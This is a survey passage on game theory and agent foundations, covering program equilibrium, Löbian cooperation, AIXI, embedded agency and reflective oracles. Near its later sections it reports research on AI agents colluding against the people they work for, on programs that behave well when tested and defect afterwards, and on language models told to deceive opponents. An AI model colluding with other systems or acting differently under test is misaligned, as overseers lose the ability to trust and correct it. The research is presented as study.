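Each player knows the table and its own type. A suspicious matcher therefore assigns a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent, to its rival having noticed. By the same calculation, a mismatcher that has noticed is 80 per cent sure that the matcher is suspicious, and one that has not noticed is 20 per cent sure. The suspicious matcher can work this out too, so it sees an 80 per cent chance that its rival is 80 per cent sure the matcher is suspicious, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival is only 20 per cent sure. The players can continue this calculation for any number of levels using the same four numbers.

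A strategy in Harsanyi's framework specifies an action for each of a player's types, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every type does the best it can given its beliefs. This lets theorists analyse a game with private information as one in which chance first assigns the types.

The convenience depends on both players knowing the table. If the matcher were unsure about the numbers, it would need more types to represent its uncertainty. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under certain technical conditions, a single set of types can include every coherent hierarchy of beliefs. That set is infinite, so a program could store only part of it.

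### Ann, Bob and the beliefs that no model can include

In 2006 Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler proved that a model of players' beliefs must leave out some beliefs if the players can reason in a sufficiently rich language. In their terms, a player's assumption is its strongest belief about the other player, the one from which all its other beliefs about that player follow. They considered the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

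Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- Suppose she does. Then Bob's assumption, as she understands it, is correct, because it says that she believes exactly this. Since she knows her own beliefs, she must believe that his assumption is right.
- Suppose she does not. Then Bob's assumption, as she understands it, is incorrect, because it says that she believes something she doesn't. So she must believe that his assumption is wrong.

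Both answers lead to a contradiction, so Ann cannot have the beliefs that the sentence describes. The sentence resembles the paradox of the knower, but its circularity comes from two people's beliefs about each other instead of from self-reference.

To turn this into a theorem, Brandenburger and Keisler defined a belief model as a set of possible states for Ann and another for Bob. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible. She believes a statement about Bob if it is true in all the states she considers possible, and she assumes it if it is also false in all his other states. Bob's beliefs about Ann work the same way. A model is complete for a language if, for every statement in that language about one player that is true in at least one state, the other player has a state in which they assume it.

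The theorem is that no belief model is complete for a language that combines standard logic with a way to express which states each player considers possible. Such a language can express "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". If this statement is true in some state, a complete model would need a Bob who assumes it and an Ann who assumes that he does, and the existence of such an Ann leads to the contradiction. The full proof shows that a model in which the statement is never true must also be incomplete.

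A richer language doesn't remove the problem, because it also lets players consider statements that they can't assume. Complete models exist for weaker languages, such as one without negation. Mertens and Zamir's result doesn't conflict with the theorem, because it covers probabilities for a restricted class of events. A missing belief of this kind may never matter to a program facing one rival, but it matters more to a theory that tries to cover everything a rival could believe.

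### Learning to predict a rival that is learning

Players who begin with poor beliefs about each other may be able to improve them during a long game. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in a repeated game who start with a prior, a probability for each strategy a rival might use throughout the game. The players update these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always choose the best reply to their current beliefs.

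Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players come to predict each other's play, and that their play approaches an equilibrium, if each player's prior has a *grain of truth*. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the rival really does. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that under this condition predictions converge even if the rival's behaviour keeps changing.

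If a program gives even a small initial probability to its rival's true strategy, that limits how often it can predict the rival's moves badly. Suppose the initial probability is 1 in 1,000 and the strategy involves no randomness. Whenever the rival makes a move to which the program gave a chance of one half or less, the probability of the true strategy at least doubles, because the move was certain under that strategy. This can happen at most nine times, since a tenth doubling would take the probability above 1.

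Some sets of strategies meet the condition easily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round and then defect forever, or to start defecting earlier if their opponent defects first. The best reply to such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's prior can include the other's actual strategy.

Matching pennies is harder. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin whose odds are fixed but unknown, and that both care only about winning the current round. Each counts the faces it has seen. The matcher shows the face it has seen more often, and the mismatcher shows the opposite of the face it has seen more often. To settle the first round, let the matcher lean towards expecting heads and the mismatcher towards expecting tails, with each lean worth half a toss. The first ten rounds are then as follows:

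| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| Mismatcher | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H |

Both players follow definite rules that produce long runs, and anyone who knew the rules could predict every move. Each player's prior covers every possible bias of a coin but gives no probability to the rule the other player is following. The matcher has seen five heads and five tails, so it gives nearly even odds to a move that is certain.

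The matcher could add the mismatcher's counting rule to its own prior. It would then learn to anticipate when the mismatcher will switch, and its best reply would be a new rule that is outside the mismatcher's prior. If the mismatcher adds this new rule, its best reply changes too.

Both players can predict each other correctly only at the game's equilibrium, where each chooses by tossing a fair coin. But a player who expects even odds from the other does equally well with any choice, and so has no reason to toss a coin.

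John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty extends beyond counting rules. He proved that in many repeated games, players cannot both learn to predict every strategy in a suitably broad and varied set and choose their own best replies from that set.

In 2001, Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young proved a stronger result for matching pennies with slightly altered payoffs, when each player knows only its own payoffs. Perfectly rational players fail to learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. A player is willing to randomize only if it believes its rival will play heads with a particular probability, which depends on the player's own payoffs. Its belief will almost never match that probability exactly, so it chooses heads or tails without randomizing. Its rival can't see its payoffs and so can't tell which it will choose.

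These results concern prediction, and players may score reasonably well without it. In ordinary matching pennies, players using the two counting rules eventually show each face about half the time, and neither gains much over the other on average. Meulemans and colleagues keep a broad prior with a grain of truth by using reflective oracles, devices that can randomize their answers to questions about programs that consult them.

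### Interactive POMDPs

Most of these games let players see every past move. A robot usually sees only part of what is happening, and its designer may describe its problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. It updates these probabilities, called its belief, after each action and observation, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time. An ordinary POMDP can include another agent only as part of the environment, for example as random noise.

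Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended the method in 2005. In the interactive POMDPs of *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, agent i's belief covers the state of the world together with possible models of agent j. If S is the set of states, the nested beliefs are:

```
level 0:  b(i, 0) gives probabilities over S
level n:  b(i, n) gives probabilities over S × M(j, n−1)

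M(j, n−1) = the set of pairs ( b(j, n−1), frame(j) )
```

Here `M(j, n−1)` contains the possible models of j at the level below. A model combines a belief that j might have with a frame, which describes j's possible actions, observations and payoffs. Because the frame includes j's payoffs, i can work out what j would do given each belief. The framework also allows simpler models, such as one in which j acts at random.

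Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrated the framework with two agents in front of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each agent can open a door or listen for growls, and it may also hear a creak when the other opens a door. Opening either door resets the tiger's position, so an agent benefits from knowing when the other is about to act. To predict this, agent i proceeds as follows:

1. For each belief that j might have, i works out j's best action.
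2. For each thing j might then hear, i works out j's new belief.
3. i adjusts the probabilities of these possibilities to fit what it has heard itself.

Each observation combines a growl from the left or right with a creak on the left, a creak on the right or silence, which makes six possibilities. One model of j can therefore turn into six after one step and 36 after two. Each added level of nesting also multiplies the work. An agent that considers ten models at every level has to solve about ten POMDPs for one level and about 1,000 for three.

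Later methods reduce the computation required by giving up some accuracy. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) replaces the full set of possibilities with a random sample. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's intentions as though both agents could see the whole state of the world. The predicted action then depends on the state rather than on a history of private observations, and the computation needed for prediction grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

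The framework can guide an agent when its rival doesn't play an equilibrium strategy or the game has several equilibria. But a level 2 agent always models its rival as level 1 or lower. If two level 2 agents meet, neither has a correct model of the other, and neither prior has a grain of truth. Sang and Chen's players had the same problem when each knew the other's numbers. Infinitely nested beliefs would avoid it, but a program can't compute with them directly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi worked with finite levels.

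### Binmore's objection to perfectly rational machines

The economist Ken Binmore had raised a more basic difficulty in 1987. Game theorists commonly described players as perfectly rational without saying how they made decisions. Binmore asked what would follow if the players were computing machines. He argued that a perfectly rational machine should be able to predict any opposing machine from a complete description of its design. But an opponent with the same abilities can work out what the first machine will predict and do the opposite, as in the proof that no program can predict every program.

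Binmore accepted that a machine could simulate others from outside the game, but argued that it could not predict every opponent perfectly while also taking part. He concluded that perfect rationality in this sense was impossible, and that game theory had to consider how players reach their decisions, including how they decide when to stop calculating.

His argument is about machines that have a complete description of each other, but the programs in Billings's contest had only the record of past moves.

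## Programs that read each other's source code, 1984 to 2026

Binmore considered letting players exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game, but he still regarded cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates in that setting. According to Barasz and colleagues, both programs worked like CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

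Howard discussed it alongside an older argument for cooperation. Two perfectly rational players in the same position should reason the same way, so each can expect the other to make the same choice, and both do better by cooperating. This argument assumes that the players are alike, which a program can check if it has access to its opponent's code.

### Program equilibrium

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's code and makes a move, and the two moves determine how many points each player gets. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could get more points by changing only their own.

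Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2 points. If one player submits any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects, so the new program gets 1 point by defecting or 0 by cooperating. In the ordinary game, a player gains by switching to defection because the opponent's move stays the same, but here the switch makes the opponent defect too.

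The equilibrium is fragile, because even an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to choose them in advance. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs by coding them as numbers. As long as these proofs reach only true conclusions about programs, no opponent can defect against FairBot when FairBot cooperates. This first version can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer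 could do.

When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their rules. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and let □ mean "Peano arithmetic proves".

1. If there is a proof of A, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, so `□A → B`. In the same way, `□B → A`.
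2. Together these give `(□A and □B) → (A and B)`.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part, so `□(A and B) → (□A and □B)`.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give `□(A and B) → (A and B)`.
5. Peano arithmetic proves line 4, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B". Both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

The argument works for cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, because the argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written. They can even use different proof systems, if the systems have enough in common.

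### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 2 points from that game when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails PrudentBot's second test, which requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot. FairBot passes, but the proof requires a system stronger than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that one, so PrudentBot has to rule out an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so for the second test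 PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that it is consistent.

In the table below, C means cooperate and D means defect. Each cell gives the row program's move, its opponent's move and the row program's points.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | D, C (3) | D, D (1) | C, C (2) | D, D (1) | D, D (1) |
| FairBot | C, C (2) | D, D (1) | D, D (1) | C, C (2) | C, C (2) |
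| PrudentBot | D, C (3) | D, D (1) | D, D (1) | C, C (2) | C, C (2) |

PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts toward DefectBot as well as toward PrudentBot itself. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this kind whose choice depends only on how its opponent treats it can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that exploiting CooperateBots could help a whole population, because DefectBots do well when there are CooperateBots to exploit.

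### Proof searches that stop

A real program can search for proofs only up to some limit, and that limit can change what it does. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If it can only search proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because any proof that DefectBot will defect is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

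Two FairBots with a limit of k characters cooperate only if a proof of their cooperation fits within k. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016; journal version 2019), Andrew Critch used a bounded version of Löb's theorem to show when it does. Let p(k) be the statement that the two programs cooperate when their limit is k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for all large k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) has such a proof for every k above some threshold.

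The proof eventually fits because a single general argument covers every k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing in that number, and a limit of one million has only seven digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit.

The theorem doesn't give an explicit value for the threshold, and *Math for AI safety* lists finding one as an open problem. Running time is another difficulty, because it grows exponentially with the length of the proof if a program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem works for any search order. If programmers put the right proof first, both programs can finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on how both programs are written, so this shortcut works best when their designers have agreed on a standard.

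### Simulation that ends at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) proposed the program mentioned earlier, which cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first, then copies the opponent's previous move. His method also turns other repeated-game strategies into programs for a single round.

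Suppose ε = 0.1, and let L be the average number of levels when two of these programs meet, counting the original program as the first. The first level always runs, and with probability 0.9 it starts a simulation, which has L levels on average.

```
L = 1 + 0.9 × L
L = 10
```

The chain therefore has ten levels on average, the original program and nine simulations. It goes beyond 50 levels only about once in 200 games. Both players cooperate however long the chain is.

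To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits a different program that cooperates with probability q against Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 1 point, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates and minus 1 if the player cooperates.

```
average points = 1 + 2 × (0.1 + 0.9q) − q
               = 1.2 + 0.8q
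```

The average is highest when q = 1, so the player does best by always cooperating. With these payoffs, this holds for any ε below one half. DefectBot gets 1.2 points against Oesterheld's program, which is less than the 2 points for mutual cooperation but more than it would get from FairBot. Oesterheld's program takes a small loss against DefectBot so that its simulation will end.

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof, and note that a program that simulates its opponents treats any two of them the same if they behave the same way. But the basic simulation program works only for two players and, like FairBot, cooperates with CooperateBot. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the approach to more players and to games in which cooperation depends on private information.

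*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the two approaches are compatible, since FairBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate in equilibrium. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates at once. A proof that it cooperates would therefore guarantee that it does, so Löb's theorem applies again. Designers who choose different methods thus avoid the problem with CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

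### Surprises and open problems

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and its mirror image CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". With a large enough proof-search limit, two CUPODs defect against each other, by the same argument that makes two DUPOCs cooperate. This happens even though CUPOD seems friendlier, because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. Critch and colleagues suggest that organizations about to open their records to each other should first adopt a DUPOC-like policy. Otherwise, the organizations could cooperate while they know little about each other and stop once they know more.

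The program CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, although each might seem to need the other to cooperate first.

A similar program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues wrote that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough limit it defects against every opponent. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so DIMCID's condition is true whenever DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore leads to a proof of its condition, which makes it defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that a proof of DIMCID's defection exists.

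Critch and colleagues ended with ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues addressed four of them in 2026, using a particular system of proof.

| | Problem | Result in Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove Löb's theorem using a proof that refers to itself, without a self-referring sentence | None |
| 2 | Find when a population that includes DUPOC will come to reward cooperation that is easy to verify | None |
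| 3 | DUPOC against CUPOD | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates |
| 4 | Run two DUPOCs on an ordinary computer until they cooperate | None |
| 5 | CUPOD against CIMCIC | Depends on an unsolved question about proof length |
| 6 | DUPOC against DIMCID | Both defect |
| 7 | Develop a full logic of provability that keeps track of proof lengths | None |
| 8 | Use that logic to calculate how long each program must search | None |
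| 9 | Build a bounded PrudentBot | Built, but its play against a copy depends on the same unsolved question |
| 10 | Build a program for a game with a third, more harmful move, which aims first for mutual cooperation and then for mutual defection | None |

For problem 3, Critch and colleagues had suggested an argument from symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, so the two should make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates. They saw a gap in this argument because the swap would also have to work inside the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a system in which swapping the two words turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

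Problem 9 is harder because PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is a DUPOC with a limit of k characters, PrudentBot has to prove that a search through all proofs of that length fails. That proof may need more than k characters. Nobody knows whether it does, because nobody knows how long a proof the system needs to show that it has no short contradictions. Two bounded PrudentBots cooperate if the proof fits within the limit and defect if it doesn't. Barasz and colleagues had expected the bounded versions of their programs to behave like the originals, given suitable limits.

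Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the models' reasoning. They still have to check that the definitions describe the intended games.

### Hidden code, weak programs and too many equilibria

All these results assume that each program can see exactly what its opponent will run. Companies often keep their code secret, and even published code may be too complex to analyse. A program with full access to a rival's code can also still fail to use it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the three best programs ignored it and played at random.

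Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which they call caution. They measured transparency from 0, when the information reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, when it identifies the opponent exactly.

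With caution at 0.5 and information about behaviour, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14. It required a transparency of 0.48 with caution at 0.8, and complete transparency with caution at 1. These thresholds come from a set of eight programs and wouldn't apply to other sets. With partial information, a version of FairBot that acts on probabilities can also cooperate with a program that defects, so it loses one of FairBot's main advantages.

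They also proved, more generally, that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, leaving aside random choices between programs. This is a problem for anyone who relies on testing, because a program that can tell a test from a real game can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards.

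Another objection is that the theory allows too many equilibria to predict cooperation on its own. Two DefectBots are still a program equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain roughly every outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

For their eight programs with full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria where cooperation is certain, equilibria where defection is certain, and one in which players choose programs at random and both cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common. Every population reached full cooperation with the eight programs, and 97.5 per cent did with a larger set of ten. This shows that cooperation can spread without an agreement, but the result covers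 only the programs that the researchers included.

Cooperation between programs can also harm people. *Math for AI safety* warns that AI agents that can read each other's code could collude against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma between two AI systems that are each supposed to report the other. In this model, more transparency between the systems makes collusion easier to sustain.

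### Language models that write and read strategies

Language models can attempt to read code that is too varied for a proof search. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand such code. They gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

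The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognizing the names of famous strategies. All the models did worse on programs that make random choices. The test is easier than FairBot's task, because the opponent is fixed and doesn't analyse the program in turn.

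Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage the two models wrote new programs, which could read each other's code and played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. From the second stage on, the models could also see the opponent's previous program and the earlier results. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and gave the models one of three instructions:

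- get as many points as possible;
- get as many points as possible without deceiving or exploiting the opponent;
- get as many points as possible, using deception where it helps.

Models under each of the three instructions did best against cooperative opponents. The other two types exploited the cooperative models, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate, and the deceptive models did not score much higher than their opponents. In a simulation of competition over many generations, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

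The same study included a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. The models that simply pursued points eventually replaced both other types in this game. The results may differ because tit for tat is easy to write for the prisoner's dilemma and common in the text that models learn from, while the coin game has no equally familiar solution.

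These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they may appear. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage, and that use then fell sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, they came to rely on simple rules about previous moves. Programs can reward and punish each other over ten rounds, so they can cooperate without reading any code. They could not reward or punish each other this way in the one-round games that Tennenholtz and Barasz studied.

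Glass tested strategies written in ordinary prose, using a game with a single decision. One player sees the other's strategy, then decides whether to share a sum equally or keep all of it. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the deciding player's strategy required. Glass paired each of the nine strategies with every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

Claude decided to share in 55 of the 81 cases. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest. A strategy that always shared came eighth, and one that always took everything came last because only the always-sharing strategy shared with it. The scoring helped the conditional strategies, since a strategy gained about as many points from being shared with once as it lost by sharing five times.

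Mirror resembles FairBot, but its rule doesn't mention proof. When Mirror met itself, sharing and taking were both consistent with the rule, and Claude chose to share. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, but Mirror's text contains no such reason to share, so a different reader could have applied the same rule and decided to take.

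## Agents that are part of the world they model, 2003 to 2026

The programs in these games start with the rules, the number of players, and often the rival's code. An agent without this information has to work out from its own observations what kind of world it is in and whether that world contains other agents.

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent for this problem, AIXI, which assumes only that its environment follows some program. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If h is the history so far and m is the last step it plans for, it chooses its next action by this formula:

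```
a(t) = argmax   Σ    max      Σ   ...  max    Σ   [r(t) + ... + r(m)] × ξ(e(t)...e(m) | h, a(t)...a(m))
        a(t)   e(t) a(t+1)  e(t+1)     a(m)  e(m)
```

Here "argmax" picks the action with the highest value. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts, and each "max" assumes that AIXI will make the best choice at that step. The probabilities come from ξ, a weighted average of the predictions of every environment that a program can generate. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. Bayes' rule then moves weight towards the environments that predicted the percepts well. If the true environment is deterministic and has a 20-bit program, AIXI will give the percept that comes next a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, by the same doubling argument as for Kalai and Lehrer's players.

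### Why AIXI cannot represent an equal

No program can compute ξ exactly, but a program can approximate it from below by running more and more environments for longer. AIXI's choices are harder to compute, because it has to compare the values of its actions exactly. Meulemans and colleagues cite a proof by Jan Leike that AIXI lies outside the class of environments it considers.

A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not on AIXI's list. If two AIXIs play matching pennies, each assigns zero probability to the rival it actually faces. In game theory, such beliefs are said to lack a "grain of truth", and nothing guarantees that the two agents' predictions will improve.

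Adding AIXI to the list doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that plans with the longer list is a different agent, and it isn't on that list either. The players who kept adding each other's counting rules to their priors had the same problem.

AIXI also cannot accurately represent itself. In Hutter's formula, AIXI sends actions to the environment and receives percepts from it, but the computation that chooses the actions happens outside the environment. An AIXI that controls a robot could learn that hammers break things, but it could not correctly represent what would happen if the robot hammered the computer that runs AIXI, because the formula assumes that AIXI will keep choosing actions until step m.

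### The problem of embedded agency

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant named this group of problems in their 2019 essay "Embedded Agency", which compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game and larger than it, and nothing in it can change how he thinks. Emmy lives inside her world. She is smaller than it, so she can't hold a complete picture of it, and she is made of the same parts as everything else, so other things can alter her and she can alter herself.

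Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four areas:

- how to choose when her choice is itself a fact about the world;
- how to model a world that is larger than her and includes her;
- how to hand a task to a successor that may be more capable than she is;
- how to keep her own parts from working against her.

An agent that knows its own code can end up choosing the worse of two options. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10, and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that doing so pays more. If it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it takes the $5. Both halves of the statement are then true, the second because the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

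The agent's logic and its information about the money are both correct. DIMCID, the program that defects against everyone, fails in a similar way. Alexei avoids the problem by treating his action as a free input to the game, so he never has to prove what he will do.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the theoretical ceiling for systems that improve themselves, though Schmidhuber is a co-author.

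The machine starts with ordinary code for solving problems and a second routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designer knows about the environment, and the reward it should seek.

1. The problem-solving code runs while the search routine goes through possible proofs.
2. The search routine looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected reward than carrying on with the search.
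3. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may have a different search routine, or none.

The comparison in step 2 is demanding because continuing the search might lead to a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine accepts is the best available, given its axioms. He acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. The self-improving systems that Ren and colleagues survey learn from experience and feedback, so they don't need a proof before each change.

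### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with machines of this kind. They considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action serves its goal. Suppose the goal is to keep a reactor from overheating, and the agent could hand control to a faster successor with the same axioms and rule.

1. The agent can't predict each action the successor will take, since the successor will meet situations that the agent has not worked through. It knows only that the successor will prove an action safe before taking it.
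2. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "the successor has proved that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
3. The two have the same axioms, so the agent needs the principle "if I can prove p, then p" for every such p.
4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent can prove this only when it can already prove p.

The agent can check each of the successor's actions itself before approving it, but then it gains nothing from the successor's speed. It can also approve a successor with weaker axioms. If its own system includes 100 extra layers of axioms, each stating that the layers below are sound, it can build a successor with 99 layers, which can build one with 98. The hundredth successor has no extra layers left, so it can't approve another of its own kind.

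A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle whenever it must justify a rewrite by relying on proofs that the new code has not yet found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. They had no satisfactory solution for agents that reason with probabilities.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences instead of relying on proof. Their algorithm treats every sentence as a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the ticket's price, between $0 and $1, is the sentence's probability. It revises the prices day by day so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

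The algorithm can also price sentences about its own prices, such as "today's price for this sentence is below one half". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below one half, because the sentence would then be true, and sell if it were clearly above, so the prices of such sentences approach one half over time. The algorithm also roughly trusts its later judgement. If it learned only that a sentence's future price will be above 0.9, it would price the sentence at about 0.9 or more today. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the trust is approximate and concerns probabilities.

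### Reflective oracles

Logical induction concerns beliefs about sentences, whereas *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) concerns agents that must predict each other's actions. It uses an oracle, a theoretical device that programs can query about other programs and that may be impossible to build. An oracle that solves the halting problem would not be enough, because it lets a program predict ordinary programs but not every program that also consults the oracle.

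A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. If M is sure to finish with output 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

- if the probability is greater than p, it answers "yes";
- if the probability is less than p, it answers "no";
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, with any odds.

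The third rule covers a program that is written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program obtains its own text and queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half. It then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no".

| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
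|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | "No" | No |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | "No" | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either, with any odds | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | "Yes" | No |
| 0 | 1 | "Yes" | No |

The oracle has to toss a fair coin. The program still does the opposite of each answer it gets, but the answers are never wrong, because the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly one half. If the program asked about 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 30 per cent of the time.

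A program could try to defeat the oracle by querying it about many values of p to find its own probability exactly. Each answer roughly halves the range of possible values, so the program can get arbitrarily close. But when it queries the exact value, the oracle's answer is random, so the program can't confirm that it has found its probability.

### Why such an oracle exists

One oracle has to answer every query about every program correctly, and changing one answer can change what many programs do. The proof treats this as a search for a fixed point.

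1. Start with any guess at the oracle, which is a list giving the chance of "yes" for each query.
2. The guess determines how every program that consults the oracle behaves.
3. That behaviour determines which answers the rules allow. This gives a set of permitted lists.
4. If the original guess is in its own set of permitted lists, it is a reflective oracle.

A generalization of a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some guess passes this test. One of its conditions, which the third rule satisfies, is that any mixture of two permitted lists is also permitted. For the contrary program, the required chance of "yes" is 1 when the guess is below one half and 0 when it is above. If these were the only permitted values, no guess would equal its required chance. The third rule permits every value from 0 to 1 when the guess is exactly one half, so that guess passes.

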